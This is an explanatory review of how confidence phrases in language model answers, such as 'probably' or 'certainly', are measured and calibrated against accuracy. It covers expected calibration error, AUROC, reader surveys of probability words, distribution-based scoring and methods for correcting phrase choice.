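# Calibration of confidence expressions in language model outputs

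## What confidence phrases are and what calibration asks of them

Answers from large language models often include confidence phrases, such as "certainly", "probably" or "I think", that express how sure the answer is. Many research papers call these phrases epistemic markers. Calibration is the match between the confidence an answer expresses and how often such answers are right. For example, if people take "probably" to mean about 70%, the phrase is well calibrated when about 70% of the answers containing it are true.

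The match between expressed confidence and accuracy matters because most people who ask a chatbot a question cannot check the answer. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* that users cannot see the model's internal computations and that its wording is the only sign of confidence they get. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models can each be right 90% of the time and still differ in value. If one of them expresses doubt mostly where it is wrong, its users have some warning about the 10% of answers that are wrong.

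### The kinds of phrase

Confidence phrases divide most broadly into hedges, which weaken a claim ("perhaps", "it could be"), and boosters, which strengthen it ("undoubtedly", "I'm certain"). In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) drew on the linguistic literature and crowd workers' suggestions to sort fifty phrases into these two groups, which they call weakeners and strengtheners. Their typology shows that both groups are varied. Some hedges make the content of a claim less precise, as "about" does in "about forty". Others, which linguists call plausibility shields, leave the content unchanged but lower the speaker's commitment to it, and not all linguists count these as hedges. Among boosters, "I'm certain it's Canberra" asserts certainty, whereas "we realise it's Canberra" uses a factive verb, one that presupposes the truth of whatever follows. Presuppositions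 are easier for a listener to miss than assertions, which can be disputed directly.

Source phrases, which linguists call evidentials, indicate where information came from, such as "according to Wikipedia" or "I heard". Naming a journal tends to strengthen a claim, while "they say" tends to weaken it. Source phrases also make answers harder to score, because "according to Wikipedia, the bridge opened in 1932" can accurately report what Wikipedia says even if the date is wrong.

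First-person forms such as "I think" are the most common plausibility shields, and they mark a claim as the speaker's own view. People also use them, and hedges in general, for reasons unrelated to doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that people hedge to be polite, especially with a boss or a teacher, and to protect their credibility in case they turn out to be wrong. For example, someone may say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" while having no doubt that the other person did. Language models learn from text full of such sentences, so there is no reason to assume that every hedge in their output reflects uncertainty.

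Even a refusal such as "I don't know" can be hard to distinguish from hedging in practice. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) had people label a chatbot's answers as admitting ignorance, expressing doubt or expressing confidence. Many answers first disclaimed knowledge and then offered some. This was partly because the chatbot had to write at least twenty tokens (words or pieces of words), which ruled out a bare "I don't know".

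An unmarked assertion is a claim with no confidence phrase, such as "It's Canberra." Readers seem to treat it more like a booster than like a neutral point between hedge and booster. In an experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), reported in *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants relied on plain statements about as often as on statements with boosters. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, accordingly count the absence of a phrase as a marker itself.

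Studies of these phrases count different words, so two studies can report different rates of hedging for the same text. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts hedges such as "seem", "might", "perhaps" and "likely", and boosters such as "clearly", "definitely" and "certainly", but it does not count "I think". It also skips any match with a negation in the three words before it, so "not clearly" does not count as a booster.

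### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It says "certainly" in 60 answers, 45 of which are right, and "probably" in the other 40, 26 of which are right. To compare these words with the model's accuracy, we have to turn them into numbers. One way is to use perceived confidence, the probability of being right that a reader takes a statement to convey. Suppose readers take "certainly" as 0.95 and "probably" as 0.70.

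| Phrase | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Perceived confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "certainly" | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| "probably" | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Both phrases promise more than the answers deliver, "certainly" by much the wider margin. The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adopted as its main measure for image and text classifiers. The method sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the share of answers in the group:

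ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here the weighted average gap is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Perfect calibration would give 0. Because the gaps are absolute values, overconfidence in one group cannot cancel underconfidence in another, and the figure alone does not show the direction of a model's error.

When models state numbers ("80% sure"), researchers must choose how to divide the scale into groups, and the result depends on that choice. Phrases are already grouped, but researchers must choose a numerical value for each one. Group size also matters. A phrase that is right 70% of the time in the long run would produce 26 or fewer right answers out of 40 about three times in ten by chance, so the gap of 0.05 is weak evidence of miscalibration. Refusals can also distort the ECE. If the model had replied "I don't know" to all forty of its "probably"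 questions, only the "certainly" answers would remain and the ECE would rise to 0.20, even though the model had become more cautious.

Users also need confidence levels that help them tell right answers from wrong ones, which calibration does not cover. This property is called discrimination, and its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is the share of such bets won, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1.

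The example has 71 right answers and 29 wrong ones, which make 2,059 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 630 pairs (45 × 14), the right answer has "certainly" and the wrong one has "probably". In another 1,039, both answers have the same phrase, and these ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore (630 + 519.5) ÷ 2,059, or 0.56, so this model's choice between "certainly" and "probably" is barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

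If the same model instead puts "probably" on all 100 answers, 71 of them are right and readers still take the phrase as 0.70, so the ECE falls from 0.14 to 0.01. The AUROC also falls, to 0.5, because every pair is now a tie. The model is now excellent by the standard measure of calibration, but its phrases no longer help readers decide which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026) gives the same warning about numerical confidence, noting that a model that gives its average accuracy as its confidence on every question can look well calibrated and still be no help in finding the errors.

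Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three open models a large set of mathematics questions, sampled ten responses to each question, and had the models state a numerical confidence. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the figures clustered at a few high values for both wrong and right answers.

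Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, give the clearest case of ECE ranking two signals the wrong way round. They used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with right answers scored 1 and wrong answers 0. Two of its components are calibration error and resolution, which measures how far each confidence group's accuracy lies from the overall accuracy. (In the running example, resolution is only 0.0024 because the group accuracies, 0.75 and 0.65, are both close to the overall 0.71. With "probably" on every answer, it is zero.) They had small Qwen2.5 models choose among five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and compared the labels with sampling agreement, which measures how consistently a model answers the same question over many attempts.

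On 842 questions for which both signals were available, the labels had a lower ECE than sampling agreement, 0.033 against 0.068. Sampling agreement had twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032, and the better Brier score. The labels' ECE was low because the confidence derived from them stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%. The largest model in the study had seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so the figures may not carry over to them. But at any model size, an uninformative signal can have a low ECE if it stays near the model's overall accuracy.

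An ECE alone is thus weak evidence that confidence phrases are useful, and developers rarely publish even that. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some.

### Accuracy and internal confidence

All the scores above compare a phrase with the truth of the answers. A phrase can also be compared with the model's internal confidence, which is an estimate of the model's certainty based on something other than its wording. Faithfulness is the match between expressed and internal confidence, and it does not depend on whether the answer is right.

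The most direct estimate of internal confidence uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, given the question. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72. Longer answers tend to score lower because more probabilities are multiplied, so researchers often take the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens, which here gives √0.72, or about 0.85. A harder problem is that the same fact can be worded in many ways. If a model splits its probability between "Canberra" and "It is Canberra", each wording scores low even though the model always names the same city.

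Sampling agreement avoids this problem by comparing meanings. Liu and Cohan have a model answer the same question several more times, then use a second language model to judge whether each new answer contradicts a given sentence of the original answer. Internal confidence in that sentence is the share of new answers that do not contradict it, so 15 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.75. The method needs only the text, so it works on commercial models whose probabilities are not public. However, it requires generating many extra answers, and any mistakes the judging model makes carry over into the estimate.

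A third approach uses the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a question. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model will answer correctly or consistently. Ghosh and colleagues found that probes could predict from very early layers whether a model's sampled answers to factual questions would disagree. But in nine of eleven combinations of model and factual task, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe first became informative. What looked like self-knowledge may therefore have been little more than recognition of which questions look hard.

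*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) illustrates faithfulness with a model that is equally likely to produce either of two contradictory answers. The model should hedge whichever answer it gives. The paper's measure compares how decisively each answer is worded with the model's internal confidence in it, and penalises both too much and too little hedging.

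If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all twenty samples, its sampling agreement is 1. If it then writes "the capital is certainly Sydney", the phrase is perfectly faithful, but the answer is false. A model that does this across many questions is faithful but badly miscalibrated. The model in the running example could be too. If its sampling agreement averaged 0.95 over the "certainly" answers and 0.70 over the "probably" answers, the phrases would match its internal confidence on average, but the ECE against accuracy would still be 0.14.

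The distinction between faithfulness and calibration affects what needs to be fixed. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer cares about accuracy, so faithful phrases don't help them if the model's internal confidence is misplaced. Rewording the phrases of a faithful but miscalibrated model won't help unless the new wording draws on some other sign of error, because the phrases already match the misplaced confidence. If internal confidence does separate right answers from wrong ones but the phrases don't reflect it, the reader misses useful information.

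### From intelligence estimates to chatbots

The difficulty of putting confidence into words predates language models. In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent (1964) recounts that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the official, who had read it as much lower. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

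Kent and a colleague drew up a table to fix the meanings of confidence phrases. It had five grades between certainty and impossibility. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take six points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take twelve. They had started with eleven phrases but gave that up because the evidence behind intelligence judgments could not support such fine distinctions. They reserved "possible", with no adjective, for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Kent also objected to using "reportedly" without explanation, because reports range from almost certainly true to almost certainly false.

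Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, resisted the scheme. Their best argument was that many readers take away only a general impression, however exact the writer tries to be. Kent granted the point, adding "I am not reconciled; I deplore it". His table never became the standard he had wanted.

In 2020, Mielke and colleagues studied chatbots' "linguistic calibration", which requires the doubt or confidence expressed in a reply to match the likelihood that it is correct. They tested BlenderBot, a conversational model from Facebook that is primitive by current standards. It answered about 29% of trivia questions confidently, and only 14% of those answers were right. The team then trained a version that expressed doubt or confidence based on a separate prediction of whether its answer was correct.

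Scoring a model raises Kent's quarrel with the poets again, because the score depends on the number assigned to each phrase. In the running example, perceived confidence of 0.95 for "certainly" and 0.70 for "probably" gives an ECE of 0.14. Kent's table puts certainty at 100% and "probable" at 75%, and those values give the same 100 answers an ECE of 0.19. If each phrase instead stands for the model's own accuracy when it uses that phrase, 0.75 for "certainly" and 0.65 for "probably", the ECE is zero by construction.

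Researchers hold four views of what a confidence phrase means. On the first, it stands for a probability that readers share, and surveys can establish the number. On the second, its meaning is given by how accurate or internally confident the model is when using it. On the third, readers judge confidence from the whole statement, including its tone, detail and grammar, so the phrase alone has no fixed value. On the fourth, a speaker uses the phrase to claim or disclaim knowledge in a conversation, and its force depends on what each party is entitled to know and how the other responds.

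## First view: a phrase stands for a probability that readers share

On the first view, English speakers broadly agree on how likely a phrase like "probably" means something is. Researchers can therefore survey a sample of people once, give the phrase a value, and use that value to score any text that contains it.

The case for scoring phrases this way is strong. The method needs only the text, so it works equally well on a commercial chatbot, a medical report or a newspaper column, and scores them all on one scale. The values come from surveys of readers, who are the people acting on the answers. Survey values can also show that a model is miscalibrated, whereas values taken from the model's own accuracy would match that accuracy by definition.

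### How far readers agree

In *Perception of Probability Words*, Fagen-Ulmschneider (2019) asked contacts on social media what percentage they attached to each of 17 phrases. The 123 people who replied were mostly undergraduates. The phrases came from an older study in which 23 NATO officers read sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia".

Kucharski, in *CAPphrase* (2026), ran a much larger online quiz on 19 phrases and published the data. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, computed the median and spread of each phrase from the 5,174 respondents. Here are eight of the phrases that appear in both surveys, with all figures in per cent:

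| Phrase | 2019 median | 2019 middle half | 2026 median | 2026 middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95 | 90–98 | 95 | 90–99 |
| Highly likely | 90 | 80–95 | 90 | 75–95 |
| Likely | 70 | 65–75 | 75 | 60–85 |
| Probable | 70 | 60–75 | 75 | 60–85 |
| About even | 50 | 50–50 | 50 | 50–50 |
| Unlikely | 20 | 10–30 | 20 | 5–30 |
| Improbable | 10 | 5–22.5 | 10 | 1–30 |
| Highly unlikely | 5 | 5–10 | 5 | 1–20 |

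The two surveys share 13 phrases. Eleven have identical medians, and the other two, "likely" and "probable", differ by five points. This is good evidence for the first view, although the medians coincide partly because people favour round numbers. About 86% of the answers in the 2019 survey ended in 0 or 5. Demographic differences in the 2026 quiz were small. For example, Americans' estimates were about 1.03 times those of Britons (Kucharski, *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*). But the respondents were volunteers, mostly native English speakers and many highly educated, so the agreement may not extend to other readers.

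Individual answers vary much more than the medians do. In the 2026 quiz, "realistic possibility" had a median of 60%, but the middle 80% of answers ran from 25% to 80%. British intelligence analysts officially use the phrase for a 40–50% chance, so most readers take it to mean a higher probability than its official definition.

Official scales have a poor record of changing how people read probability phrases. Fagen-Ulmschneider compares the 2019 survey, whose respondents put "unlikely" at 20%, with Kent's scale, which grouped it with "chances about even" at about 50%. The NATO officers knew Kent's scale, but the analyst who presented their results remarked that they clearly weren't using it. If phrases have shared values, researchers have to find them by asking readers.

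The spread of survey answers affects how the model is scored. In the running example, the model was right in 65% of the answers where it wrote "probably". The 2019 survey's median for that word is 70%, which makes the model slightly overconfident. But the model is underconfident for the quarter of respondents who put "probably" at 60% or lower, and overconfident by at least ten points for the quarter who put it at 75% or higher.

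### From one number to a distribution

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) keeps the idea of a shared scale but represents each phrase as a probability distribution instead of a single value. One reason is that a person who says "high confidence" usually has a range in mind, perhaps 80–100%, and the range differs between people. The other is that a distribution can distinguish phrases with the same average. "Exactly equal probability" and "maybe" both centre on 50%, but "maybe" is much vaguer.

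They use Beta distributions, which are curves between 0 and 1 determined by two positive numbers, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and for a given mean, a larger α + β makes the curve narrower. Their example for "maybe" is Beta(2,2), a broad hump centred on 0.5.

To fit a curve to survey answers, they choose the α and β that reproduce the mean and variance of the answers. For the 2026 quiz, this gives roughly Beta(12.9, 4.9) for "likely", which has a mean of 72.6% and a standard deviation of 10.3 points. For "realistic possibility", which has a mean of 57% and a standard deviation of 20.5 points, it gives about Beta(2.8, 2.1), nearly as wide as the curve for "maybe". Both surveys collected one number per person for each phrase, so the width of these curves reflects disagreement between people and leaves out the range any one person has in mind.

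### Recomputing the calibration error

The ordinary ECE puts each answer in one confidence group, or bin. With distributions, each answer counts toward every bin, weighted by the probability that its phrase's distribution gives to that bin. A bin's accuracy is the weighted share of right answers in it, and its confidence is the weighted average of the confidence values that fall inside it. The ECE is still the weighted average of the gaps between the bins' accuracy and confidence.

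Suppose a model answers 20 questions, writes "maybe" every time and is right in 10 of them. With "maybe" as Beta(2,2) and five equal bins, the calculation looks like this:

| Bin | Share of each answer | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.104 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.248 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.296 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.248 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
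| 0.8–1 | 0.104 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Accuracy is 0.50 in every bin because every answer is split in the same proportions. The weighted average of the gaps is 0.17.

We now add 20 answers that use "likely", 15 of them right, and represent "likely" by Beta(4,2), which has a mean of 0.67. Each "likely" answer contributes a weight of 0.263 to the top bin and only 0.007 to the bottom one. The top bin's accuracy rises to 0.68 because most of its weight now comes from "likely" answers. The bottom bin's accuracy barely changes, to 0.52. The ECE for all 40 answers is 0.14.

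The first result is odd. If "maybe" stood for 0.5, a model that was right half the time when using it would have an ECE of zero. When "maybe" stands for a distribution, a model that uses only "maybe" can't score below 0.17, whatever its accuracy, and with many narrow bins the minimum rises to about 0.19. This is because the formula treats the confidence behind each "maybe" as a random draw from the distribution, unrelated to whether the answer is right. Some draws are near 0.1 and others near 0.9, and the model's accuracy can't match them all. Vague phrases therefore raise the ECE even when the distribution's mean equals the model's accuracy. Vagueness is a problem for readers, but it is a different fault from miscalibration, and ECEs computed from distributions aren't comparable with ECEs computed from single values.

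Representing each phrase as a distribution has a practical advantage. When each phrase has a single value, plots of accuracy against confidence change a good deal with the number of bins. Wang and colleagues found that their curves, which use distributions, stayed much the same. Their formulas become the ordinary ones if every distribution shrinks to a single point.

### Correcting the choice of phrase

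Ordinary calibration methods adjust a number, for instance by turning every 0.9 into 0.7. A distribution that stands for a phrase is harder to adjust, because a slightly altered curve such as Beta(2, 2.2) doesn't match any particular English phrase. Wang and colleagues instead adjust how often a speaker uses each phrase. They do this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the most efficient way to rearrange one distribution into another.

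The method first gives every possible swap a score. To score the swap from "likely" to "maybe", it replaces every "likely" with "maybe", recomputes the ECE, and divides the change by the share of answers that contained "likely". If "likely" appears in 20% of answers and the swap lowers the ECE by 0.03, the score is −0.15, so the swap is worth making. An algorithm then chooses how much of each phrase's use to move to each other phrase. It minimises the total score, with a penalty for changing the overall mix of phrases too much. The result can be read as advice to the speaker. If 30% of the weight on "likely" moves to "maybe", the speaker should change 30% of their uses of "likely" to "maybe".

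Their experiments used settings that discourage such splits, so the advice consists mostly of complete replacements. They also warn against following it blindly. Changing every "present" in a radiologist's reports to "maybe" might improve calibration, but doctors would learn much less from the reports.

The radiology data came from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The team collected 2,662 pairs of reports from patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan within 12 hours of each other. They treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the CT report as the truth, since CT scans show more detail. A language model extracted each condition and its confidence phrase from the reports. The distributions came from a survey of 142 radiologists. Even these specialists disagreed about some words. For example, 17.6% of them put "possibly" at 10–25%, and 16.9% put it at 25–75%.

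The radiologists tended to be underconfident when they used weak phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used strong ones such as "likely". They were generally underconfident about atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, and overconfident about more ambiguous conditions such as infection. Individual radiologists also favoured different phrases, such as "may" or "likely".

For edema (fluid in the lungs), the method's recommendation was to replace "present" and "likely" with "may". For atelectasis, the recommendation in the paper's main text is to replace "absent" with "may", but in a figure caption it is to replace "present" with "may". Only the main text's version would raise the stated confidence, as needed to correct underconfidence. On reports held back for testing, the changes lowered both the calibration error and the Brier score. But a computer made the substitutions,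 and nobody has yet shown that radiologists would accept the advice or could change their habits to follow it. The CT reports are also an imperfect standard, because they too contain confidence phrases.

Wang and colleagues also tested language models on two sets of questions: SciQ, which consists of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The models picked a phrase for each answer from a list of twelve that GPT-4o had generated, along with a distribution for each. To compare their method with older ones, the team reduced each distribution to its mean. The ECEs before and after correction were as follows:

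| Model | SciQ, before | SciQ, after | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The correction helped wherever the original error was large. Histogram binning, an older method that replaces each confidence level with its observed accuracy, did about as well, but it produces numbers, so it doesn't help a writer choose wording.

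The lower ECEs overstate the benefit to users. GPT-4o answered about 35% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in this test. A model that gave 35% as its confidence on every question would have a Brier score of about 0.23, and GPT-4o's corrected phrases scored 0.21, so they were only slightly more informative than a constant. This kind of correction can't make them much more informative, because it depends only on the phrase, not on the answer. When it changes 30% of the uses of "likely", it can't pick out the 30% whose answers are most likely to be wrong.

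In the same study, Wang and colleagues also had the models choose phrases from the 2019 survey, with distributions fitted to the survey's answers. All three models had a higher ECE with these phrases than with GPT-4o's list. On TruthfulQA, the ECE was 0.37 rather than 0.26 for GPT-4o, 0.43 rather than 0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.44 rather than 0.30 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They conclude that it works better to let a model propose its own phrases and rely on its own understanding of them.

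That conclusion depends on what the score is for. If readers understand phrases as the survey respondents did, the higher figures are closer to what they experience, because the lower ones are based on a scale that readers don't use. The two lists also differed in their phrases and in the widths of their distributions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the readers' scale.

### Whether models share the scale

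People and models share a scale only if models attach roughly the same probabilities to phrases as people do. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested this with 14 phrases, 94 people in the United States and ten models. Participants read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and estimated how probable Maria thought it was. The study used statements that nobody could check, so that participants' own knowledge would not influence their answers.

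The researchers scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same number for that phrase, to the nearest five points. Individual people averaged 17.6%. GPT-4 scored 24.4% and Gemini 25.4%, and seven of the ten models beat the average person. The lowest scores were 11.1% for OLMo 7B and 8.1% for Gemma 2B. Most models thus gave typical human answers, and their answers varied less than people's did. Giving the most popular number for every phrase would score only 27.6%, which shows how much people differ in the numbers they give.

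The models did worse when they could assess whether the statements were true. Belem and colleagues repeated the test with true and false trivia, where the task was still to estimate the speaker's confidence. Across the six best models, the average estimate was 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger difference than people showed. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. A further 400 science statements produced gaps of about 6 to 17 points in every model but one.

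The bias also affected writing. ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages in which scientists called a finding "probable". For human-caused climate change, its headline used "conclude". For a link between vaccines and autism, which is false, it used "suggests" and "possible". The second headline understates the confidence of the scientists in the passage, though many readers would welcome its caution. The bias is a particular problem if researchers use a language model in place of surveyed readers to score answers. The model would tend to interpret answers as less confident when it treats them as false, which could make another model look better calibrated than it is.

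*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, by Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (*npj Complexity*), found larger differences between people and models. According to Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* (2026), the researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA models and ERNIE-4.0 assign probabilities to 17 phrases across dozens of scenarios. For 13 of the phrases, the models' answers differed significantly from people's. Models and people agreed closely on "almost certain" and "almost no chance" and least on phrases in the middle of the range. GPT-4 often put "likely" near 80%, while people put it at about two-thirds. GPT-3.5 was sometimes closer to people than GPT-4.

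The size of the "likely" gap depends on which people the researchers use as the standard. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the human figure as 65%, which leaves a gap of 15 points. The gap would be 10 points against the 2019 survey's median of 70%, and 5 points against the 2026 survey's median of 75%.

Changing a pronoun, which has nothing to do with probability, also changed the models' estimates. When the researchers replaced "they" with "he" or "she", the estimates for several phrases varied less across scenarios, and some models returned nearly the same value each time. Ballon reports that this happened with either pronoun, while Kejriwal attributes it to changing "he" to "she". Constant values are consistent with the first view, but on that view they shouldn't depend on the pronoun.

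Estimates also often shifted when the prompts were in Chinese instead of English. This may not be an error, because Belem and colleagues point out that the Chinese equivalents of phrases like "probable" may have different meanings. If they do, each language needs its own survey.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign probabilities to 11 phrases shown without a surrounding sentence. They compared the answers with averages from an earlier review of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people and matched their averages for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models tended to give higher values than people for the other phrases. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

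Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to match it, and later asked the same model what number that phrase stood for. Most models gave roughly the original number, though a few did no better than chance. Overall, current models' definitions of these phrases seem to match the human scale fairly well, but that doesn't show that the models follow the scale when they choose phrases for their own answers.

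### Combinations and settings

The main objection to the first view is that no list of phrases can be long enough. People and models combine phrases freely, as in "I'm fairly sure it's probably Canberra", and no simple rule gives the value of a combination from the values of its parts. In the 2019 survey, adding "highly" moved "likely" up by 20 points but "unlikely" down by only 15. "Probably" had a median of 70%, so "probably not" should be 30%, but respondents put it at 25%. In the studies of people that Petridis and colleagues used, the average values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% rather than 100%.

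Wang and colleagues answer that researchers can add any new phrase whose meaning they can measure, by running another survey or asking a language model. This works for common expressions. But each combination of phrases needs its own entry, and surveying every combination a chatbot might produce would no longer be the cheap, one-off exercise that made the first view attractive. Scoring whole statements requires no list of phrases.

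Context is a harder problem for this view, because the same words can convey different probabilities depending on who is speaking and how serious the event is. Defenders can reply that using a distribution of probabilities for each phrase accounts for some of this variation. If readers take "likely" to mean 60% in some settings and 85% in others, a survey that covers both will produce a wide distribution, and the score will reflect that uncertainty.

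The reply only partly succeeds. A wide curve records how much readings vary but can't show which reading applies to a given answer, and it raises the lowest ECE a model can reach. Some disagreements also don't fit a Beta curve. Surveys of "possible" find one group of people who put it near zero and another who put it near 50%. No Beta curve has peaks in both places, so a fitted curve would describe neither group well. Wang and colleagues used one survey for radiologists and another for language models. If every field needs its own survey, readers share a scale only within a given setting.

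## Second view: a phrase means what the model's own record shows

On the second view, a confidence phrase means how often the model is right when it uses that phrase. Suppose a model writes "perhaps" in 200 answers, 190 of them right, and "surely" in another 100, 60 of them right. From this model, "perhaps" means 95% and "surely" means 60%. The model is badly miscalibrated by the values readers give these words in surveys, but anyone who knows its record can still learn a lot from its wording, because an answer with "perhaps" is fairly safe to use and an answer with "surely" needs checking.

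*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) defends this idea on the grounds that people also interpret phrases differently from one another. A model that uses phrases differently from people can still be informative if each phrase corresponds to a consistent level of accuracy. This approach also handles differences between fields better than surveys do, because researchers can calculate separate values for "likely" in medicine and law from the model's answers, without recruiting new readers for each field.

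Some evidence suggests that models' phrases carry this kind of information. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) examined the reasoning that language models wrote while classifying classroom talk, and found that words such as "might", "could" and "think" were more frequent when the classification was wrong. But how informative the wording is depends on the task. *CoRA* (2026) used surface features of models' written reasoning, a broader category than confidence phrases, to predict whether their answers were right. Many of the AUROCs on medical and science questions were between 0.50 and 0.60, little better than chance. Prediction worked better on mathematics, where one model reached 0.741 after special training.

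### Marker confidence

Liu and colleagues define the marker confidence of a phrase as the model's accuracy on the answers that contain it:

marker confidence = right answers containing the phrase ÷ all answers containing the phrase

Each value belongs to one model and one dataset. In the running example, the values are 0.75 for "certainly" and 0.65 for "probably".

The study tested seven models on seven datasets covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, medicine and law. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no or multiple-choice answer with one confidence phrase. Each model then extracted the phrases from its own answers, and GPT-4o mini handled the cases where that failed. Answers with no phrase formed a separate category.

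The team computed each phrase's marker confidence on a dataset's training questions, then used it as the model's confidence whenever the phrase appeared in answers to test questions. The test questions came either from the same dataset or from one of the others. For comparison, the models also stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The first three columns of figures are average ECEs in per cent:

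| Model | Phrases, same dataset | Phrases, other datasets | Stated numbers | Rank correlation of phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.09 | 15.95 | 22.70 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.58 | 24.81 | 24.46 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.85 | 23.60 | 21.84 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.66 | 20.38 | 17.98 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.78 | 10.40 | 8.86 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.65 | 17.15 | 12.79 | 0.16 |
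| GPT-4o | 8.55 | 11.84 | 7.56 | 0.28 |
| Average | 8.17 | 17.73 | 16.60 | 0.21 |

The phrases' average error within a dataset is 8.17%, about half that of the stated numbers, but the comparison favours the phrases. Their values are fitted to the model's past accuracy, whereas the numbers are taken at face value. A model that gives a confidence of 90 for answers that are right 70% of the time has an error of 20 points, which the same kind of fitting would remove. Even with this advantage, GPT-4o's phrases had a higher error than its numbers. When the phrases' values came from a different dataset, the phrases did worse than the numbers for six of the seven models, though the difference for Mistral was tiny.

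A low error within a dataset is also weak evidence that the phrases are informative, since assigning every phrase the model's overall accuracy would produce a low error too. This error mostly measures how closely the test questions resemble the training questions. It averaged 6.25% on the medical dataset and 6.68% on the mathematics dataset, but 15.97% on MMLU, which mixes many subjects.

### Why the error grows on another dataset

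In the running example, the values 0.75 and 0.65 give an ECE of zero on the 100 answers that supplied them. On another 100 questions of the same kind, chance would produce an ECE of about 0.05, even if those values were the model's exact long-run accuracies. Now suppose the model answers 100 harder questions:

| Phrase | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Value from the easier set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
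| "certainly" | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| "probably" | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The ECE is now 0.20 because the phrases' old values are too high for a harder set of questions. The model is still right more often with "certainly" than with "probably", and the AUROC has risen slightly, from 0.56 to 0.60, so the phrases separate right answers from wrong ones at least as well as before.

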